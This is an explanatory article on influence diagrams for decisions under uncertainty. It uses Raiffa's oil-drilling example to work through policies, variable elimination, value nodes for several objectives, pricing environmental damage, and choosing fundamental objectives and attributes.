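# Influence diagrams with several objectives

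## How an influence diagram represents and solves a decision

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles that describes a decision under uncertainty. Its nodes represent a decision maker's choices, the uncertain quantities, and the value of the result. Its arrows, or arcs, show which of these depend on which, and what the decision maker knows when making each choice. Once an analyst has attached numbers to the nodes, the graph fully defines a mathematical problem that a computer can solve to find the best course of action.

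Influence diagrams came out of intelligence work. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that they first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the US Defense Intelligence Agency's information. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree, in which every sequence of choices and events has its own branch. They wanted smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgments, and found that the new graphs also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the founding paper at the start of the 1980s, and the journal *Decision Analysis* later reprinted it. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) stress that computers can process the diagram and people without mathematical training can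 read it.

### The driller's problem as a diagram

The standard teaching example comes from Howard Raiffa's book *Decision Analysis* (1968). A wildcatter, someone who drills for oil at unproven sites, must decide before his option on a site expires whether to drill there. In the version that Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study* sets as an exercise, drilling costs $70,000. After that cost, he loses $70,000 if the hole is dry, gains $50,000 if it is wet and gains $200,000 if it is soaking. If he doesn't drill, he gains and loses nothing. For $10,000 he can first commission seismic soundings of the rock. A closed structure is a promising result, an open one is middling, and a diffuse pattern, which the Harvard exercise labels "no structure", is a bad sign.

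The driller's technical advisers supply the probabilities. The table's three middle columns give the chance of each test result for each kind of site.

| Oil content | Chance | Closed | Open | Diffuse | Payoff from drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −70 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 |

Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, draw this problem with six nodes. The two rectangles, Test and Drill, are decision nodes, each with a list of alternatives. The two circles, Oil content and Seismic result, are chance nodes, each with a list of possible states and their probabilities. The two diamonds are value nodes, one for the cost of the test and one for the payoff from drilling. A value node assigns a number to each combination of states of its parents, which are the nodes with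 arcs leading to it. The total value of an outcome is the sum of the two numbers.

The meaning of an arc depends on the kind of node it points to, and Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give the current definitions in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*. An arc into a chance node shows probabilistic dependence, meaning that the parents' states fix the probability distribution at that node. Seismic result has arcs from Oil content and Test because the result depends on the oil in the ground and on whether anyone takes the soundings. An arc into a decision node shows information available when the decision is made. The arc from Seismic result to Drill means that the driller has seen the result when he decides about drilling. An arc into a value node shows what the value depends on, so the drilling payoff has arcs from Drill and Oil content,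 while the test cost has only one, from Test.

The absent arcs matter just as much. No arc runs from Test to Oil content, because testing doesn't change how much oil is there. No arc runs from Oil content to Drill, because the driller must choose before he knows the oil content, which makes the decision difficult. An arc between chance nodes doesn't have to follow the order in which people learn things. The driller sees the seismic result before he sees any oil, but the arc runs from oil to result because a geologist can more easily judge how often a dry site gives a diffuse pattern than how often a diffuse pattern means a dry site.

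### Policies and memory

A policy is a rule that fixes the choice at every decision node for everything the decision maker may know there. "Test, then drill if the result is closed or open" is a policy, but "Drill" is not, because it leaves open whether to test. If the driller tests, he can drill or walk away after each of three results, which makes eight possible rules. If he does not test, he can still drill or walk away, so ten policies differ in their effects. It is practical to evaluate all ten, but evaluating every policy quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) gives the example of a single decision with ten alternatives and four parents with three states each. The parents have 81 joint states, and any of the ten alternatives can be chosen for each, so there are 10^81 policies.

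Most methods for avoiding that enumeration assume no forgetting, or perfect recall, which means that at every decision the decision maker remembers all earlier decisions and everything known when making them. In *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013), which uses a variant of the same example, the driller knows both his earlier choice about the test and its result when deciding about drilling. Diagrams often leave out the arcs for these memories, and the reader has to supply them.

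The assumption is natural for one person working on one site, but it fails for an organisation whose members cannot talk to each other. In *Decision programming for mixed-integer multi-stage optimization under uncertainty*, Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2022) give the example of military patrols out of contact. Suppose the driller's head office orders the soundings and a crew without a radio decides whether to drill. The crew must do the same thing after a closed result as after a diffuse one, so nobody can work out the best response to a closed result separately. Salo and colleagues point out that step-by-step solution fails here because the best choice in one branch of the problem depends on the choices in other branches. They instead turn the whole diagram into a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Terho and colleagues have since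 made this approach faster for diagrams with many states per node.

### Expected utility and the best policy

To compare policies, decision analysts give each outcome a utility, a number whose expected value ranks risky choices. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the driller, with *o* for the oil content, *s* for the seismic result, *t* for the choice about the test and *d* for the choice about drilling, the formula is

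EU(policy) = Σ P(*o*) × P(*s* | *o*, *t*) × [U₁(*t*) + U₂(*o*, *d*)]

where the sum runs over every combination of oil content and seismic result, the policy fixes *t* and *d*, U₁ is the test cost (−10 or 0) and U₂ is the payoff from drilling. Money serves directly as utility here. If the driller drills without testing, the expected value is 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20.

The best policy overall comes from the same ingredients, with a maximum wherever the driller chooses and a sum wherever chance decides:

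max over *t* of Σ over *s* of max over *d* of Σ over *o* of P(*o*) × P(*s* | *o*, *t*) × [U₁(*t*) + U₂(*o*, *d*)]

Variable elimination evaluates this expression from the inside out and removes one variable at a time. Suppose that the driller tests.

The first variable to eliminate is oil content. Multiplying the chance of each oil state by the chance of a closed result in that state gives 0.05 for dry, 0.09 for wet and 0.10 for soaking, which sum to 0.24, the total probability of a closed result. Weighting the drilling payoffs by the same three numbers gives 0.05 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.10 × 200 = 21, and dividing by 0.24 gives an average payoff of 87.5 for drilling after a closed result. The same calculation applies to the other two results.

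| Seismic result | Probability | Average payoff if he drills | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.24 | 87.5 | Drill |
| Open | 0.35 | 32.9 | Drill |
| Diffuse | 0.41 | −30.5 | Do not drill |

With oil content removed, a short table indexed by the seismic result remains. The next step removes the drilling choice by taking the better alternative in each row, which gives 87.5, 32.9 and 0. Averaging these over the three results removes the seismic result and leaves 32.5, or 22.5 after the cost of the test. The last step compares this with 20, the value without the test, and takes the larger. The best policy is therefore to test, and to drill if the result is closed or open. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013) reaches the same policy and the same $22,500 by working back from the ends of a decision tree's branches, taking an average at every chance point and a maximum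 at every choice.

The soundings raise the value of the site by 12.5 and cost 10, for a net gain of only 2.5. If they cost 13, the driller should skip them.

It also depends on treating money as utility, which a driller with little capital might refuse to do. In the Harvard exercise, the wildcatter owns $100,000 and would only just accept an even bet between losing it all and gaining $300,000. He would also pay $60,000 to insure against an even chance of ruin. With the utility of ruin set at 0 and that of owning $400,000 at 1, these answers and one more like them fix a few points on his utility curve. If straight lines join the points, doing nothing scores 0.50, drilling without a test 0.46, and the policy that was best for money 0.49. The first and last scores are so close that which option is better depends on the curve's shape between the points. Replacing money with utility changes only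 the numbers in the diagram's value nodes.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Swapping the order of a sum and a maximum can change the result, and the driller's figures show why. The table below gives the value of the site with a test, before subtracting the test's cost, when the maximum over drilling is taken at each of three points in the calculation.

| When the calculation picks the drilling choice | What the driller knows when he chooses | Value |
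|---|---|---|
| After averaging over both oil content and result | Neither | 20 |
| After averaging over oil content only | The seismic result | 32.5 |
| Before any averaging | Oil content and result | 55 |

The top row shows the crew without a radio, which must choose one action for all three results and so gains nothing from the soundings. In the bottom row, the calculation picks the best action separately for dry, wet and soaking ground (0, 50 and 200), as if the driller knew the state of the ground before drilling. Only the middle row matches the arcs in the diagram. Taking a maximum too early in the calculation can overstate a policy's value but never understate it.

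The bottom row also has a legitimate use. *DAVID* (2013), an account of an early influence-diagram program for the Macintosh, explains that adding an arc from the amount of oil to Drill shows what it would be worth to know the amount in advance. Here, that value is 55 − 20 = 35 for a driller who would otherwise drill without testing, so no test of the ground could be worth more to him.

Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, derive the general rule by starting from the last decision. By then all earlier choices and observations are fixed, so the decision maker averages the payoff over whatever is still unobserved and picks the alternative with the highest average. That maximum then serves as the payoff for the previous decision, and the process repeats back to the first. The order of these steps is strict only between a decision and an observation.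 *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) notes that the decision maker can average over chance variables observed at the same stage in any order, and can maximize over two successive decisions in either order if no observation comes between them.

The order in which variables are removed matters because removing a variable creates a new table over all the variables it was connected to, and a table's size grows exponentially with the number of variables in it. A good order keeps the tables small, but Jensen and colleagues observe that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

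### Size compared with a decision tree

The driller's decision tree has 16 endpoints: four if he does not test (walk away, or drill and find one of three things) and the same four after each of the three test results. The diagram has six nodes. The difference is modest here, but each added variable multiplies the number of paths through a tree and adds only one node to a diagram. A problem with 20 yes-or-no variables has over a million paths through its tree, while its diagram has 20 nodes plus the value nodes. The analyst must supply more numbers for nodes with more parents, so a diagram saves little when every variable is linked to every other.

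A tree also needs its probabilities in the order in which the driller learns things. The first is the chance of a closed result, 0.24, and the next is the chance of a dry hole given a closed result, which is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.21. The diagram uses the geologist's figures as they are, and the solution method converts them.

Trees still have the advantage of showing which states are possible only after certain choices. Salo and colleagues note that a diagram does not show this. If the driller skips the test, he gets no seismic result, so his tree has no result branches after that choice. In the diagram, the result node needs an artificial "no test" state, which a reader finds only by opening the node's table.

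### When goals compete

The driller's two value nodes could safely be added together because both were in dollars. The handbook appendix *Influence Diagrams* includes a similar requirement, "one value measure", among the method's traditional rules, along with no loops and no forgetting. A driller who also cares about environmental damage has no such common measure to start from.

An objective is something the decision maker wants more or less of, such as profit. An attribute is the quantity, such as thousands of dollars, that measures how far a policy achieves an objective. An exchange rate is how much of one attribute the decision maker would give up for one unit of another. A policy is undominated if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With a single objective, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility, and the value node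 needs only that objective. When objectives compete, the modeler must decide what the value node should contain.

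## Representing several objectives and costs in one diagram

Suppose the driller cares about environmental damage as well as money. Marinescu and colleagues score the damage at 10 points for taking the soundings, plus 18, 12 or 8 points for drilling a dry, wet or soaking hole. A modeler can include these scores in the analysis in four ways, which differ in the preferences they can express and in how many numbers they require. The table compares them for a problem with five attributes, each with four levels.

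| Representation | Preferences it can express | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|---|
| One value node with every attribute as a parent | Any | 1,024 |
| Several value nodes, added together | Each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the others are | 20 |
| Several value nodes feeding a combining node | Sums, products and mixtures of the two; other formulas at a higher computing cost | 20 and a formula |
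| Attributes as chance nodes, scored outside the diagram | Any rule that can rank finished options | None in the diagram; a score for every option outside it |

### One value node

Influence diagrams originally had exactly one value node. To include two objectives, profit and damage, the modeler gives each its own node, calculates both from Test, Drill and Oil content, and draws an arc from each to the value node. *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013) requires the value node to hold real numbers so that the choice between alternatives is always unambiguous. The modeler therefore has to settle any conflict between profit and damage in the value node's table, one entry at a time.

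The table lets the decision maker assign any value to each combination of attributes. A driller may think that a point of damage hardly matters on a very profitable site but matters a great deal on one that loses money, and he can fill in the table accordingly. However, the number of entries grows quickly. His profit can take eight values and his damage seven, which makes 56 entries, although only eight of those pairs can occur. Five attributes at four levels each would need 4⁵ = 1,024 entries, and few decision makers would sit through an interview long enough to fill them in.

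The modeler could instead omit the two attribute nodes and draw arcs directly from Test, Drill and Oil content to the value node. The value node's table would then have only 12 entries, but each would be a single number combining money and damage, and readers couldn't tell how much each contributed.

### Value nodes that add up

The driller's original diagram had two value nodes whose numbers were added. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, gives the general convention that each term gets its own value node when the utility function is a sum. Costs enter as negative values, like the −10 for the soundings. No extra symbol marks the addition. In *Default potential in super-value nodes*, a discussion among the developers of OpenMarkov, a program for building influence diagrams, one developer notes that the values are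 implicitly summed when a diagram has several value nodes and nothing to combine them.

Using several value nodes instead of one makes the tables smaller in Bielza and colleagues' example of a power company. The company can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none, and can first pay $1 billion to test the advanced design's components. Three value nodes represent the cost of the test, the profit from an advanced reactor and the profit from a conventional one. Their tables have 44 entries in total, while a single value node with all five of the problem's variables as parents would need 144.

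In the same example, the regulator will not license the advanced reactor if the test result is bad. The modeler rules out building it after a bad result by giving that combination a value of −M, where M is so large that no optimal policy will include it. This requires making the test result a parent of the advanced reactor's value node, which increases the node's table from 9 entries to 36.

A driller with two objectives, payoff and damage, can represent them with summed value nodes in two ways. If he has an exchange rate between damage and dollars, he multiplies the damage by it and enters the result as another cost. If he has none, each value node can return a payoff and a damage figure, such as (−10, 10) for the soundings, and the program sums the two separately. Marinescu and colleagues call the second form a multi-objective influence diagram. It has the same graph as an ordinary influence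 diagram and differs only in the contents of its value nodes.

Adding values together is a strong assumption about preferences, and the decision maker has to check the conditions that justify it. The number of value nodes, however, is partly a matter of notation. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) proves that any diagram with summed value nodes has an equivalent with only one, whose sole parent is a yes-or-no chance node. The conversion turns values into probabilities, so on a scale where −70 becomes 0 and 200 becomes 1, a payoff of 50 becomes a 0.44 chance of "yes". If a further node copies one of several such nodes at random, its chance of "yes" is the average of theirs, which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. The single value node is small, but a reader would struggle to find the driller's objectives in the resulting diagram.

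### Combining nodes

Tatman and Shachter (1990), in *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*, introduced the combining node, which they call a super value node. It is a value node that takes other value nodes as parents and combines their numbers into one. The driller's diagram could have one value node for payoff and another for damage, with arcs from both to a combining node that contains the formula "payoff minus price times damage". The exchange rate then appears in one place, where anyone can see and change it.

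A combining node can also multiply its inputs. A doctor might judge a treatment by multiplying years of life by the quality of those years, because extra years are worth nothing at zero quality. Combining nodes can also feed into other combining nodes, forming a tree of sums and products. For instance, if the driller's company keeps its licence only with some probability, the value of its future business might be that probability times the difference between income and the cost of damage.

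Strictly, only value nodes may be parents of a combining node. For this reason, a user on Bitbucket asked OpenMarkov's developers to block arcs from chance and decision nodes (*Arcs from chance or decision nodes to super-value nodes are allowed*), but the team closed the request as invalid after a meeting. A modeler can follow the strict rule without losing anything. For example, if damage matters more on a site near a river, the location can be a parent of the damage node rather than of the combining node.

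Tatman and Shachter wanted to solve influence diagrams with dynamic programming, which works through decisions backwards, one stage at a time. A program can do this only if the total value splits into parts that it can handle separately. The combining node marks where those splits are.

### Why sums and products can be solved in steps

Let f be a value that depends on the oil content *o*, and let g be another value that does not. Averaging over the oil content gives

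Σ P(*o*) × [f(*o*) + g] = [Σ P(*o*) × f(*o*)] + g

Σ P(*o*) × [f(*o*) × g] = [Σ P(*o*) × f(*o*)] × g

In both lines g stays outside the average, so the program can remove the oil content from f without changing the table for g. The same holds when it takes a maximum over a decision that affects only f, unless f is multiplied by a negative g. That reverses the order of the alternatives, so the choice with the highest f becomes the worst. This is why Shachter and Peot restrict products to values that are zero or more.

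Most other formulas do not split in this way. Suppose the driller rates profit and environment from 0 to 10 and considers an outcome only as good as the lower of the two ratings. The environment rating is certain to be 5, and the profit rating is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The two possible outcomes are then worth 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average. A program that averaged the profit rating first would get 5 for both objectives and return 5, which is twice the true value.

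The cautious wildcatter in the Harvard exercise, who owns $100,000, has the same difficulty even though only money is involved. Paying $10,000 for the test matters far more to him if he ends up with $20,000 after a dry hole than if he ends up with $290,000 after a soaking one. His utility curve applies to his total wealth, so he cannot convert the test cost and the drilling payoff into utility separately and then add them.

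When a combining node uses an unusual formula, the program has to merge the value nodes before it starts solving the diagram. The merged table covers every variable in the original tables, and if those tables have no variables in common, its size is the product of their sizes. Such a combining node is easy to draw, but it saves no computation compared with one large value node.

### How long the merging can wait

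Even with a plain sum, the program must merge some terms, because sooner or later a decision affects several of them. The driller's payoff and damage both depend on whether he drills. The program can average over the oil content in each table separately, which gives an average payoff of 87.5 and an average damage of 11.6 for drilling after a closed result. But it must combine the two tables before it picks the drilling choice, because optimizing them separately would select drilling for the payoff and not drilling for the damage.

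Shachter and Peot trace these steps for a process with two periods. Their diagram could describe a well that its owner services once a year. Each year's income depends on that year's service and on the well's condition at year's end.

1. The program averages over the final condition, which appears only in the second year's income.
2. It picks the best second service for each condition that the well may have reached at the end of the first year. The first year's income plays no part in this choice.
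3. Both incomes now depend on the well's condition at the end of the first year, which the owner cannot see when choosing the first service. The program merges them into one table.
4. It averages over that condition and picks the first service.

When the incomes are merged affects both the size of the tables and the form of the answer. With three possible conditions and two kinds of service, merging at the start would give a table of 36 entries, whereas merging at step 3 gives a table of six. Merging early would also make the rule for the second service depend on which service the owner chose the year before. That rule would still be correct, but the extra information never changes the choice, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it does.

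Tatman and Shachter solve diagrams by removing nodes and reversing arcs until only a value node remains. Luque and Díez (2004), in *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super-value nodes*, identify two weaknesses in this procedure. Each arc reversal requires a division, like the one that converts the geologist's figures for use in a decision tree. The procedure also tends to leave unnecessary variables in the policies, as in the rule for the second service.

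Their alternative applies variable elimination to the combining nodes' formula, so that value nodes merge only when removing a variable requires it. For plain sums, *Bucket Elimination* (2013) uses the basic step of separating the terms that involve the variable from those that do not, and working only on the former. With products, the rules of algebra can delay the merger further. An example is the company whose value is licence × (income − damage), where each word stands for a table.

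- If the oil content affects only income, the program averages inside the bracket and leaves the other two tables alone.
- If it affects income and damage, the program can still average each separately, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.
- If it affects the licence too, the program has to merge something, since the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. But it can first multiply out the bracket to get licence × income − licence × damage, and then build two moderate tables instead of one that covers everything.

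Luque and Díez first described their algorithm as much more efficient in general than arc reversal. In the journal version (2010), they wrote more cautiously that it is faster in most cases and generally needs less memory. In a longer technical report (2008), they also wrote that it may simplify sensitivity analysis, which tests how the best policy changes when the numbers change. These are their own assessments, but there is good reason to expect a gain, because a program that merges tables later usually handles smaller ones.

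Products also fit into existing software more easily than sums. Programs for probabilistic inference often group variables into clusters and pass tables between the clusters, combining them by multiplication. Shachter and Peot find that a product of values fits into this scheme directly, while a sum requires the program to carry each term as a separate variable. They end by calling for a simpler way to handle sums, which are by far more common in practice.

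### Scoring outside the diagram

The remaining approach leaves out value nodes. Fenton and Neil had used Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams with only chance nodes, to predict the safety or reliability of critical systems. In *Making decisions* (2001), they point out that predicting how safe a system is is not enough to decide whether to deploy it, because the decision depends on several criteria. They therefore pair the network with multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for rating options on several criteria and combining the ratings into a ranking.

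The analyst keeps each attribute as a chance node, enters one option at a time as if the choice had already been made, and reads off the resulting attributes. These go into a table with one row per option, and a scoring method ranks the rows. The method can use limits, votes or weights, and the analyst can change any of them without changing the network. This works well for a single choice among a few options. It also separates the forecasts from the value judgments, which helps when people agree about the forecasts but disagree about the values.

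It fails to find good policies when one decision prepares for another. Suppose the analyst wants to compare testing with not testing. The attributes depend on what the driller does after the test, and a network without values can't show which results justify drilling. If the analyst assumes that the driller always drills, testing gives an expected payoff of 10 and an expected damage of 24.2. Drilling without a test gives 20 and 14.2, which is better on both counts, so the test looks worthless. If the analyst assumes that he drills half the time whatever the result, the figures are 0 and 17.1 with the test and 10 and 7.1 without it, and the test again looks worthless. The test is useful only if the driller can use its result to decide whether to drill, and both assumptions rule that out.

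The analyst can fix this by making each complete policy a row. This is easy for the driller, who has only ten policies, but it brings back the enumeration that influence diagrams were meant to avoid. Alternatively, the analyst can score the final decision first and work backwards, as a diagram with value nodes already does. This is sound if the scoring rule splits into steps.

Scoring averages can also hide how often bad outcomes occur together. Dry ground gives the driller both his worst payoff and his worst damage, but average payoff and average damage don't show this. The averages are enough for an additive score, but a driller who especially fears losing money and ruining the site at once would need the probability of each combination of payoff and damage. *A Bayesian network based framework for multi-criteria decision making* makes a related criticism of existing methods, most of which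 treat outcomes as certain and rate each criterion as if it were independent of the others. It proposes putting the criteria in a Bayesian network and influence diagram, where the links between them are explicit.

### Putting a price on the driller's damage

Marinescu and colleagues find that four of the driller's ten policies are undominated. The first one in the table below illustrates how expected damage is calculated. The soundings cause 10 points of damage for certain. The driller then drills if the result is closed or open, and hits dry ground with probability 0.20, wet ground with 0.21 and soaking ground with 0.18, which adds 0.20 × 18 + 0.21 × 12 + 0.18 × 8 = 7.56 points.

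Once the driller sets a price *p*, in thousands of dollars per point of damage, every policy has a single score, its expected payoff minus *p* times its expected damage. The last three columns give the scores at three prices.

| Policy | Payoff | Damage | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 | 17.56 | **13.72** | 4.94 | −12.62 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.20 | 12.90 | **5.80** | −8.40 |
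| Test, drill only if closed | 11 | 12.78 | 4.61 | −1.78 | −14.56 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The differences between rows give the prices at which the best policy changes. Testing and then drilling on a closed or open result earns 2.5 more than drilling untested and causes 3.36 points more damage, so it is worthwhile only while the price is below 2.5 / 3.36, or about 0.74 ($740 per point). Between that price and 20 / 14.2, or about 1.41 ($1,410 per point), the driller should drill without testing. At higher prices, he should leave the site alone.

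Testing and drilling only on a closed result is not the best policy at any price, even though no other policy beats it on both objectives. It outscores doing nothing only at prices below 0.86, and it outscores drilling untested only at prices above 6.34. At prices between about 2.4 and 7.6, a driller who already has the seismic result should drill if it is closed and walk away if it is open, although at those prices he should not have taken the soundings in the first place. If the driller instead faces a limit of 13 points on expected damage, this policy has the highest payoff of the four within that limit, unless he is willing to make a weighted random choice between drilling untested and doing nothing.

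The price *p* per point of damage also determines how much the soundings are worth. By keeping the driller from drilling after a diffuse result, they save 12.5 in expected losses and 6.64 points of expected damage, but they cause 10 points of damage themselves. If he would otherwise drill untested, he should therefore pay at most 12.5 − 3.36*p* for them. At a price of 1, this is 9.14, less than the fee of 10. An analyst who left damage out of the diagram would value the soundings at 12.5 and wrongly advise him to buy them. If the soundings caused only 5 points of damage, they would prevent more than they caused. Leaving damage out would then undervalue them, and a higher price per point would make testing more attractive relative to drilling untested.

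## Choosing which objectives the value nodes measure

A price per point of damage is meaningful only if the driller knows what the points measure and why he cares about it. The modeler therefore has to settle the list of objectives before asking for any exchange rate. Franco and Montibeller (2011) describe this kind of work as far from trivial, mainly because it requires articulating and defining several objectives and finding an attribute for each. Omitting an objective or including one twice can make a bad policy look best.

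### Means and ends

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who wrote a textbook on multiple objectives with Howard Raiffa in 1976, separates what people value for itself from what they value because it leads to something else. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call these fundamental objectives and means objectives. Knowledge is a means objective for a student who wants it only to earn a higher salary, but a fundamental objective for one who simply enjoys knowing things.

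Suppose each of the driller's damage points stands for one tonne of exhaust from his trucks and rig, and the exhaust makes people in a nearby village ill. If an analyst asks the driller why he wants lower emissions, he can say that breathing the exhaust makes people ill, but if asked why illness matters, he has no further reason to give. Lower emissions are therefore a means to the end of protecting people's health.

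In the diagram, a means belongs upstream of the value nodes. It is a decision node if the driller chooses it directly, and a chance node if it depends on his choices and on luck. Emissions is therefore a chance node, with arcs from Test, Drill and Oil content. It has an arc to another chance node, Illness, and of these two only Illness has an arc to a value node. Adding an arc from Emissions to a value node would mean that the driller would pay for lower emissions even if the amount of illness stayed the same.

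Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) points out that an objective can be an end in one decision and a means in another. The driller wants profit for what it will buy, but his diagram can stop at profit because none of his decisions about this site affect what a dollar will buy him later.

Means are still worth listing because they suggest new alternatives. The driller might think of a cleaner rig when he looks at the Emissions node, and of air filters for the houses when he looks at the Illness node. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney argues for putting values first because alternatives matter only as ways to achieve them.

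### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose that each tonne of emissions causes two days of illness in the village, and that the driller would pay $500 to prevent one day. Preventing a tonne is then worth $1,000 to him. Drilling without a test is still his best policy at that value. It causes $14,200 worth of illness on average and scores $5,800.

Now the modeler adds a value node for emissions, since everyone agrees that emissions are bad. When asked what a tonne is worth, the driller thinks of the illness it causes and answers $1,000. The diagram then subtracts $14,200 for illness and another $14,200 for emissions, so drilling without testing scores −$8,400 and the best policy is to leave the site alone. Because the diagram counts the same illness twice, the driller gives up a site worth $5,800 to him.

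To find the mistake, the modeler should look at the graph, because each price is reasonable alone and checking the value nodes one at a time will not reveal it. Wherever arcs lead from one separately valued attribute to another, the modeler should ask whether the decision maker would still care about the first if the second stayed the same. If the driller says yes because emissions also harm crops, the modeler should add a separate node for crop loss with its own price.

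Benefits can be double-counted too. Bond and colleagues mention profit and market-share growth as plausible objectives for a manager launching a product. If the manager wants market share only for the profit it brings, valuing both will favour plans that use low prices to gain market share.

### Choosing an attribute for each end

Once the driller has settled on health as an end, he needs an attribute to measure it. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, find that people typically give this choice too little thought, and name five properties a good attribute should have. The table applies them to the villagers' health.

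| Property | What it requires | An attribute that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each level describes a clear consequence | "Moderate illness", which could mean ten sick days or a hundred |
| Comprehensive | The levels cover all the consequences that matter | Days off work, which leaves out children and retired people |
| Direct | The attribute describes the end itself | Tonnes of emissions |
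| Operational | Someone can obtain the figures and make tradeoffs with them | Each villager's health over a lifetime |
| Understandable | Readers of the analysis can grasp what a level means | A concentration of fine particles, to readers who don't know what is normal |

Keeney and Gregory also distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a measure that people already use and interpret in the same way, such as dollars or days of illness. Where none exists, the analyst can construct a scale. For damage to the landscape, level 0 might be "no visible trace after a year" and level 3 "a permanent road and a cleared site". Without such descriptions, a driller cannot sensibly say whether he would pay $740 to avoid a point of damage.

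A proxy attribute measures something related to the end, such as emissions when the end is less illness. Proxies are popular because the figures are easy to get. The driller can calculate his emissions from fuel receipts, but he would have to survey the village to count sick days.

### Replacing a proxy with the end

A proxy leaves part of the analysis to the decision maker's intuition. To put a price on a tonne of emissions, the driller has to estimate how many days of illness it causes and multiply that by what he would pay to avoid one day of illness.

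People seem to do this badly. In an experiment on pollution control, researchers had each participant assess utilities twice, once for combinations of control cost and pollution-related illness, and once for combinations of control cost and emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Nearly all participants gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it caused a substantial loss of expected utility. The experiment covered only one kind of proxy, so the size of the bias may differ for others. But even a moderate bias would change the driller's choice. His price for illness implies $1,000 per tonne of emissions. If he overstated that by half, he would use $1,500, which is above the $1,410 at which leaving the site alone becomes the best policy.

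A diagram that values Illness instead of Emissions makes the calculation explicit. A health expert can estimate how emissions affect illness, and the driller only has to say what a day of illness is worth.

Measuring illness instead of emissions can also reveal opportunities. Suppose that for $3,000 the driller could fit air filters in the village that halve the illness per tonne. If the value node measures emissions, the filters add to his costs and bring no benefit. If it measures illness, they reduce the cost of a tonne from $1,000 to $500. His best policy is then to buy the filters, test, and drill if the result is closed or open, for a score of $10,720 instead of $5,800.

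Information can be worth more as well. Suppose that there is a 0.25 chance that the wind will blow towards the village during the drilling season, in which case each tonne causes five days of illness. Otherwise, each tonne causes one. The average is still two days per tonne, so a driller without filters who knows nothing about the wind should still drill untested. With a reliable forecast, he can do better:

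- If the wind will blow towards the village, a tonne costs $2,500 in illness, and he leaves the site alone.
- If it will blow away, a tonne costs $500, and he tests and then drills on a closed or open result, for a score of $13,720.

His expected score is 0.75 × $13,720 = $10,290, so the forecast is worth $4,490 to him. The forecast would be worth nothing in a diagram whose value node measured emissions, because the wind doesn't change how much the rig emits.

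This improvement requires extra judgments. Emissions can take seven values and the wind two, so Illness has 14 combinations of parent states. If the modeler describes illness with three levels, each combination needs two probabilities, and the third follows because the three sum to one. That makes 28 probabilities, plus one for the wind, whereas the proxy needed a single price. Assuming a constant number of sick days per tonne for each wind direction reduces the total to three numbers. If no one can estimate these, the longer diagram may only replace one guess with several.

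The extra nodes are unnecessary if the driller can neither affect nor learn about the link between emissions and illness, and if each day of illness costs the same however many there are. He can then value emissions at $1,000 per tonne, as long as he calculates that price from two days of illness per tonne at $500 per day instead of guessing it.

Sometimes a decision maker is given a fixed list of attributes and has never considered which objectives they serve. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (Butler, Dyer and Jia, 2006) explores a method for this case. The decision maker first identifies her objectives, then builds a model that predicts performance on each objective from the attributes, and finally states her preferences over the objectives. The predictions come from her own judgment, so the method separates facts from values without requiring an outside expert.

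### Objectives that people leave out

All of this assumes that the driller can say what his objectives are. Bond and colleagues tested how well people do this in three studies of business students. Participants first wrote down every objective relevant to a decision of their own. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to what they had written. A ticked item without a match counted as a missed objective.

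| Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of MBA programme, already made | 62 full-time students | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of MBA programme, already made | 70 executive students | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship, still open | 28 students | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missed objectives were important to the participants. In the first study, 71% missed at least one of their own top five. In the second, participants ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had missed the most important one. The internship students missed about half of their objectives, even though they had a week to think and were encouraged to consult others. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had listed 7.4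 on average and those they had missed 6.8.

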